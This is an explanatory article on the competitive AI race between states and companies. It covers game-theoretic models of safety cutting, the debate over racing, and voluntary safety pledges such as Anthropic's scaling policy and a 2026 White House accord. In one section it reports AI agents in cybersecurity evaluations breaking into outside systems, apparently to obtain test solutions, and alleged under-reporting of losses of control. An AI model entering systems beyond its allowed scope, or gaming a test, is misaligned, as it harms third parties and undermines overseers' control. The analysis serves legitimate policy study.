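# Norms, rules and cooperation between states and companies in a dangerous AI race

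## The AI race and the actors in it

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. These systems are models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text, images and other data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Models increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer or the internet with little human supervision. A *frontier developer* is a company or state programme that builds models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

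An AI *race* differs from ordinary commercial rivalry in that the competitors value arriving first so highly that they accept more risk to gain time. The prize that might justify this risk is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and after it superintelligence, which would far exceed them. AI systems that do AI research could shorten the time between the two, because each generation would help to build the next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some writers expect the first state to reach superintelligence to be able to take over the world. Others answer that espionage would soon erase any lead, or that slow procurement and production would still delay the use of brilliant ideas. The dispute is unsettled, but competitors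 only need to believe the prize is real for a race to occur.

### The developers and their governments

The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI. In China, the large technology groups Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with one another and with younger firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Chinese models trail the American ones, though perhaps not by a comfortable margin. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel covered by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the United States has the advantage but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. Cooperation would be easier if the gap were wider, because a leader far ahead could slow down with little risk of losing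 its lead, and a follower with no hope of winning might welcome a freeze.

Commercial pressure pushes all of these companies forward, yet many people inside them want a way to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described a statement of July 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing* means deliberately controlling how soon anyone builds AI systems above a given capability. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would require, which they said the world lacks. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the option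 of a pause. A *pause* is a halt to work that raises capability, while safety research and the use of existing models may continue. Experts told Nolan that the signatories appealed to government because a company that slows down alone risks falling behind less cautious rivals.

The Trump administration has both urged the race on and held its own companies back. Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024, before he returned to office, a commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In November 2026, he told CBS that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to leave the country "in a deep second position", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026). Yet in the early summer his officials had restricted American models directly, with few rules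 and little transparency, as Nolan described. Export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from users for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. So Washington will restrain its developers when it sees a reason, but Trump objects to losing the lead and to accepting rules from outside. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he rejected any "globalist" regulation of the technology, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

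Xi Jinping, China's president, called at the same summit for the two countries to coordinate so that AI stays under human control. His government already has AI rules, although Trump told CBS that "China has no guardrails". Khaleej Times reported that China has complex regulations on how companies and people use AI, and that some Chinese companies are deliberately scaling back their models' hacking abilities. In October Beijing proposed export controls on advanced AI, including agents that can plan and coordinate on their own, according to the Mint opinion column *Rogue Chinese bots*. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the American account of a two-sided race is partly a projection, although it could become true if Beijing responds to it.

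### Others with leverage

*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Outsiders can withhold it more easily than ideas or talent, and a few companies dominate its supply. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the leading AI chips; TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them; and the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines TSMC uses to print the circuits. These firms give Taiwan and the Netherlands an influence over the race that their own AI developers do not. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that American restrictions on advanced chips had caused fresh friction before the Shenzhen meeting, as had the abrupt resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a scandal with an alleged Chinese spy.

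Cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the United States and Alibaba and Tencent in China, own data centres and rent them out. Several of them also develop AI or invest in developers. A provider can cut off a customer, and can at least sometimes tell what the customer's programs are doing. Frontier developers spend heavily on compute before it brings in revenue, so their investors could make safety practices a condition of funding. But investors also want a return, which delays would postpone.

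The European Union's strongest source of influence is its market. Its 2024 AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters. American states have courts and consumer-protection statutes, and California, home to most of the leading American developers, has begun to use them. Outside bodies called *independent evaluators* also test developers' models or check their safety controls. One is METR, a research organisation that OpenAI and Anthropic have both approached for reviews of their models' behaviour. Much less formal groups have also found things that the companies had not disclosed.

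### Why this is not a classic arms race

Comparisons with the nuclear arms race are common and often useful, and later sections rely on them. But governments controlled the nuclear warheads during the Cold War, so a government that signed a treaty could order its own armed forces to obey. Private companies build frontier AI, and a treaty between states binds them only through a national law that applies it to them, called an *implementing law*. A government that cannot pass or enforce such a law cannot keep the commitments it made in the treaty.

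AI also has civilian uses, which account for most of the money. A model that helps a hospital find weaknesses in its network can also help an intruder exploit them, and the data centre that trains it looks much like any other. Banning the whole technology would mean giving up benefits that both sides want, so an agreement has to restrict only part of it. That is harder than limiting the number of weapons. As Rendall and colleagues observe, planes and missiles are easy to count and AI is not, and the available measures of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same systems and each conclude that it was ahead.

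The biggest difference concerns accidents. Rendall and colleagues see two familiar dangers in a race, that a rival may pull ahead and that the competition may start a war, and a new one, that people may lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than they are. A loss of control by one competitor would harm all of them, including the careful ones. This has a partial precedent, since an accidental missile launch could also have destroyed both superpowers. Still, each competitor in the AI race has a stronger interest than usual in its rivals' safety practices, and this shared interest is the main reason to expect that they might cooperate.

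Until 2026 this was largely an argument about the future. In July of that year, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. The agents appear to have been after the test's solutions. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April, after a configuration error left supposedly sealed tests open to the internet. Meta has also said that its systems hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In October Tencent became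 apparently the first large Chinese company to acknowledge such an incident. Its agents had made 2,818 mostly unsuccessful attempts to get information from a rival's map service, such as which entrances visitors to parks and zoos use, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. None of these episodes came close to the catastrophe that Rendall and colleagues fear, and Anthropic attributes its own more to faulty test arrangements than to models with aims of their own. But they showed that a developer's mistake can affect outsiders in another country, and that the developer may be slow to notice. Hugging Face detected and contained its intruders days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own test.

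### The ladder of instruments

The means of restraining a race range from loose understandings to treaties with inspectors. The loosest is the *norm*, a shared expectation about conduct that rests on reputation and reciprocity instead of law. Several states have given assurances that humans will stay in charge of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, which is an emerging norm. The great advantage of norms is that they need no negotiation, but they tend to be crude and may fail when someone badly wants to break them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to the norm on launch decisions. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system for automating these decisions, and a weaker state that was losing ground might again find such a system attractive.

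A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law compels a company to keep, such as the accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026. A *conditional commitment* is a promise that binds a company only if named competitors do the same. It is meant to avoid the problem that experts described to Nolan, since a company that makes one does not have to slow down alone.

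Unlike voluntary promises, national law can be enforced. One example is the export controls that interrupted access to Anthropic's models, but governments can also use older laws that don't mention AI. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the agent incidents, under its unfair competition law and the doctrine of public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Whatever the outcome, a lawsuit can obtain information that a voluntary promise cannot. But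 national law has limited reach, and a Californian injunction has no effect on a laboratory in Hangzhou.

An agreement between states can be modest, like the decision of the United States and China in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The strongest form is a treaty with its own institution, and the usual example is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It created a permanent organisation in The Hague that sends inspectors into member states, including to privately owned chemical plants. Nothing comparable exists for AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, who considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The absence of a treaty in 2026 does not show that norms and weaker agreements are useless, because cooperation between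 states has often developed slowly from norms through weak bilateral deals to institutions. For now, states have to rely on those norms and weaker agreements.

Three more terms help describe what can go wrong with an agreement. Suppose the United States and China agree that for one year no developer in either country will train a model above a certain capability. Each side needs *verification*, a means of checking that the other is keeping the agreement, such as inspectors in data centres or records of chip use. Both sides fear *breakout*, a secret or sudden move by one party to gain what the agreement forbids, for instance by training the banned model in a data centre that the inspectors do not know about. The *response window* is the time the other party has to detect the breakout and act before it becomes decisive. If the forbidden training takes six months and the inspectors need four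 to find it, the other party has two months left to protest, retaliate or resume its own work.

Suppose instead that the American developers stop and the Chinese ones do not. *Catch-up time* is how long a halted leader stays ahead of a follower that keeps working. A leader with a year of catch-up time can stop for a few months to see whether others do the same without losing its lead, but one with a few weeks can hardly stop unless its rivals stop on the same day.

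## Why competitors cut safety, and the argument over racing

A developer can lose a narrow lead through caution even if it never stops work, because testing a model or delaying its release gives a close rival time to catch up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this problem. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and writers on AI races still cite it.

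### A model of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

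Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that they know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. The follower would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower gets 1 − *e*, so staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower is indifferent between the two when

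*s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *D*/*e*.

If the leader were any safer than this, the follower would gain by undercutting it, and the leader would have to cut its own safety to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might get there gradually, each shaving a little off its precautions in response to the other. The process stops at *D*/*e*. (If *D* is larger than *e*, the leader can afford complete safety.)

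With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If the lead then doubles to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Nobody can measure enmity between real companies or governments, so these percentages are not forecasts. But they show that a race becomes safer when the leader is further ahead or when the competitors mind losing less.

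### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range, and the more teams there are, the closer the best two tend to be. The average gap between them is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. If enmity is 1 and capabilities lie between 0 and 1, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for two teams that know each other's capabilities, and 83% for five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

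More surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. It is about 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know both. A team that doesn't know any capabilities gains only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting safety, and it bears the extra risk even if it would have won anyway. But a team that knows its rival is just ahead also knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win. However, Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

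*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. In its model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close have more reason to compete. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models competition between states, supports the first of these effects. In that model, if hostility between the rivals is only moderate, or if the weaker one has little capability, the state that is behind deploys the dangerous technology only if it first catches up with the leader. Publishing an accurate ranking of developers could therefore reduce competition when they are far apart and increase it when they are close.

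Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, object that Armstrong and colleagues ignore how teams adapt to one another over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include this adaptation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm passes the level that safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. They race when that risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. A firm that is pacing itself in the lead advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself.

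Their formulas also show how much risk makes pacing worthwhile. If both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race at full speed, and safety research moves at half that speed, keeping to the pace of safety research lowers that growth by five percentage points. Both firms are then better off pacing if racing would carry a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year. That threshold is surprisingly low for firms that care only about profit, but a risk above it does not guarantee that both will pace.

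In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other's moves, so information about rivals helps sustain a mutual slowdown. A firm that can hide its best systems until release gains more by breaking the slowdown, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the older model, teams choose their level of safety once, and learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut it. Transparency is therefore most useful while competitors still have time to react to what they learn.

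### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Both teams can lose by cutting safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader has an expected payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both had kept complete safety, the leader would still have won, and they would have received 1 and 0.5. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this a collective action problem, in which all would do better if all cooperated, yet each believes it is in its interest to defect. By cooperating they mean maintaining an acceptable investment in safety, while the companies could still compete in everything else.

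Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customers penalize them for their failures. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

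How hard the problem is to solve depends on which game the competitors are in. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a *stag hunt*, each side does better by cooperating if the others will, and by racing if they won't. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the following payoffs for a country deciding whether to race.

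| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival will hold back. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so holding back is better if *p* is greater than one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better however likely the rival is to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on anything but the order of the payoffs, and the threshold of one third is only an illustration. In a stag hunt, assurances and inspections can make holding back the better choice by raising *p* above the threshold. A prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, so the payoffs themselves have to change, for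 instance through penalties.

Some recent models look more like the stag hunt. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster relative to their profits want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. But when they cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out hoping the other will stop first.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation likelier, and each corresponds to a quantity in the table or to *p*:

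- **High trust** between developers raises *p*.
- **Shared upside**, a large gain from mutual cooperation, raises the payoff when neither races.
- **Low exposure** means that a party which cooperates alone does not lose much. It raises the payoff in the bottom row.
- **Low advantage** means that a party which defects alone does not gain much.
- **Shared downside**, a heavy loss when everyone defects, lowers the payoff when both race.

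Trust is probably the scarcest of these between the United States and China. Exposure is lower for a country with a long catch-up time. The agent incidents of 2026 gave competitors some reason to believe in a shared downside.

### The case for racing

Advocates of racing usually want a particular country to win, most often the United States. They expect AGI soon, and they expect it to give whoever controls it a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. If they are right, a rival's victory could be worse than the dangers of hurrying. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake. Advocates usually fear that an authoritarian state would use AGI to entrench its rule and extend it across the world. In the model's terms, their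 enmity is close to 1. It may even be higher, since people who used the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" were saying they preferred disaster to defeat.

Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it, slowing down at the critical moment to work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result that the leader takes more safety precautions the further ahead it is. Another argument is that safety research needs advanced AI, because results from weaker models may not hold for stronger ones and because capable models could do some of the research. If so, slowing AI development would slow alignment research too. It would also postpone whatever cures and economic growth AGI might bring.

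Finally, advocates of racing doubt that rivals would return their restraint. They reason as players do in the prisoner's dilemma. If a rival is going to race anyway, most of the danger exists whether or not one joins in, and holding back only adds the risk of losing.

### The replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interest. For part of their argument, they grant that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. They name five ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe: misaligned systems could seize power, people could misuse obedient ones, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, a series of disruptions could break down society, or humans could gradually hand over control. Alignment directly addresses only the first. Addressing the others also requires laws, negotiations and institutional changes, which take time even when the technology moves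 quickly.

Critics of racing also dispute the claim that safety research needs fast progress. Much of that research consists of tests meant to show when a model is too dangerous to build or release, and such tests are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. These are good reasons to doubt that racing helps safety overall, but they do not refute the narrower point that some safety research requires powerful models.

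Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage might require a very large lead, and that this lead would be hard to keep. Espionage could erase it, and a country facing defeat might sabotage its rival's data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could still open a wide gap. But it would also make losing control of AI more likely, and if that happened, no country would hold the advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments choosing between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and varies the winner's advantage from nothing to winner-takes-all. Such a risk is harder to justify when the advantage is smaller.

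Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust their payoffs in three steps. They first lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, but racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the prize is doubtful. This only makes a country indifferent between racing and holding back if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 for the benefits of cooperation and perhaps deterrence, which produces a stag hunt. On these numbers, the danger of mutual racing is not enough to make restraint the better choice. If mutual racing were worse than outright defeat, holding back would be the better reply even to a rival that raced, but the paper mentions this possibility and sets it aside.

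Rendall and colleagues reply to Aschenbrenner. His plan seems to require that China not attack while the United States builds superintelligence, and that the United States then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. It also requires the United States to use its lead to improve safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader does this automatically, but a real government could use the lead to extend its dominance, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the agreement between the papers is not independent confirmation.

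The hardest argument to answer is that if one side holds back, nobody else will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless. They reply that no country has that certainty, and that a country's own conduct affects its rival's, because racing persuades the rival that it must race too. They also want verification to give trust a basis and penalties to deter defection. This seems right, but it makes the case against racing depend on inspections and penalties that states have yet to establish.

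### Is China racing?

Beijing's intentions matter a great deal here, but they are hard to establish. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were releasing many advanced models for anyone to download. Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chips, allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race and concludes that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to build superintelligence. Some of those actors stand to gain from this story. OpenAI, for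 example, has argued that rules on its use of copyrighted material would harm America's prospects against China.

Some of this evidence is out of date. In October 2026 Beijing proposed controlling exports of advanced AI. The lack of such controls was supposed to show that there was no race, although a government may also restrict dangerous technology for safety reasons. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public, and a secret programme would not be mentioned in speeches. They also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

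The two sides may also mean different things by a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing only if the aim of reaching AGI before others mainly drives its AI policy. China could fail to meet that definition while its companies still cut safety to save time as they compete with one another and with American firms. The model assumes only that competitors value winning and can gain speed by taking risks.

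Evidence about China's intentions can change the decision only for American officials who already think that mutual restraint is better than winning alone. Suppose officials put the chance that China will hold back at 50%. Under the stag-hunt payoffs they should hold back too, but under the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs they should race, even if they were sure that China would hold back.

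## Voluntary commitments by companies

A company that wants its rivals to believe it will hold back can start by promising this publicly. A voluntary commitment needs no legislation and can take effect the day the company signs it. In a stag hunt, such a promise helps if it raises the other companies' estimate of *p*, the probability that the company will hold back. They have little reason to raise that estimate unless breaking the promise would harm the company.

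Much of the harm to a company that breaks a voluntary commitment is to its reputation. Hospitals, banks and governments may not want to buy from a developer they have caught breaking its word, and investors may worry about losing those customers. Employees who joined a company because of its safety policy can resign or talk to journalists if it abandons the policy. Public statements can also become evidence. In its complaint against OpenAI, California contrasts OpenAI's public reports of incidents with what the company allegedly told investigators, and a company that promised audits and never held them would invite a similar comparison. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that federal regulators, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs are all investigating alleged AI harms more aggressively.

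Legislators may turn a company's pledge into law. Companies' voluntary safety frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI.

Voluntary commitments don't work if outsiders cannot tell whether the company has kept its word. A pledge therefore needs defined circumstances in which it applies, a required action, an observer who can check compliance, and a penalty for breach. For example, "We will withhold any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon until an outside laboratory confirms that our filters work" includes all of these except a penalty, while "We will develop AI responsibly" includes none of them.

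### The record of the 2023 pledges

The fullest evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises concerns eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. These included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published before the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

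The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Nine others scored between 37% and 53%, and Apple scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports.) Every company published what its models could do, which also helps to market them.

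These scores measure disclosure, so they can understate or overstate how well a company keeps its commitments. A company may guard its model weights well without saying so, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and too much detail would help thieves. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no such models. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

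The scores also don't show that the pledges changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, signing may have shown which companies were careful without making them more careful. The researchers recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as fulfilment and require each company to report publicly on what it has done, for example after six months.

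### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, before those recommendations appeared, 16 companies made a more ambitious promise at a summit in Seoul. They included the leading American developers, Mistral in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

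In the text, the companies promise to stop, but each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. Home governments may contribute to the thresholds and receive information that the public does not, but only "as appropriate". The text assigns nobody to check compliance and includes no penalty. It also allows the companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons.

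Outsiders could at least check whether companies published their frameworks. About a year after the deadline, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such a framework, including Anthropic. If their count is complete, at least four of the original 16 companies had not produced one.

Even a clear commitment with a named observer may not be enough to make companies comply. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute knew it lacked access but could not compel the companies to provide it.

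### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was much more specific. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which said the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

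The policy did lead Anthropic to develop classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The company needed them to meet ASL-3, which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls the policy an "internal forcing function" because staff worked faster on safeguards when they could not launch a model without them. It also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Anthropic is judging its own policy here, and its rivals might have written frameworks anyway, but the company did put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025.

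Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. One reason was that it had been hard to tell whether the condition for pausing had been met. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

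Anthropic had also hoped that governments would join in by the time its models reached the higher levels, where one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards alone. Governments moved slowly, and the US government shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. The research institute RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

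The race itself was behind these reasons. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. They also write that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any pledge has this problem if the company that made it also decides when it applies.

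People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. A footnote in the second version of the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although it had been easy to get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Some employees seem to have encouraged that impression. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, one reader recalled that Anthropic staff, in almost every conversation on the subject, had called the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments.

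A pledge can fail even if it has a trigger, a required action and a penalty for breach, because the company can withdraw it. Anthropic announced the change to its pledge openly and gave its reasons before the most demanding requirements took effect. It lost some people's trust, but that presumably did it much less harm than a long pause would have. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first, but came to think it was better than keeping a promise that Anthropic would not have followed in practice.

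Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic would keep the ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did, but security against theft by states became a recommendation. Anthropic also introduced a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not regard as hard commitments, and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. These reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund think this is a real gain in transparency, and that no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But Anthropic still largely judges its own progress, because the policy requires outside review of a report only if Anthropic has significantly redacted it and the model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large,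 leading research teams.

Version 3.0 also removed references to cyber operations, a capability Anthropic had previously kept under assessment. Companies choose which dangers their pledges protect against, and Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyber operations were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That may be correct, but from April onwards Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations during tests.

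The most important change for the race is that, under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with weaker requirements for future models and adopts stronger ones if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it started with strict requirements and could relax them if its rivals did not match them. If every developer in a close race took the new approach, none would strengthen its requirements unless they made matching pledges together.

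### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had entered outside systems, Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, while the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed for theirs. The text is a page long and commits the six companies to four layers of control:

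1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
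4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

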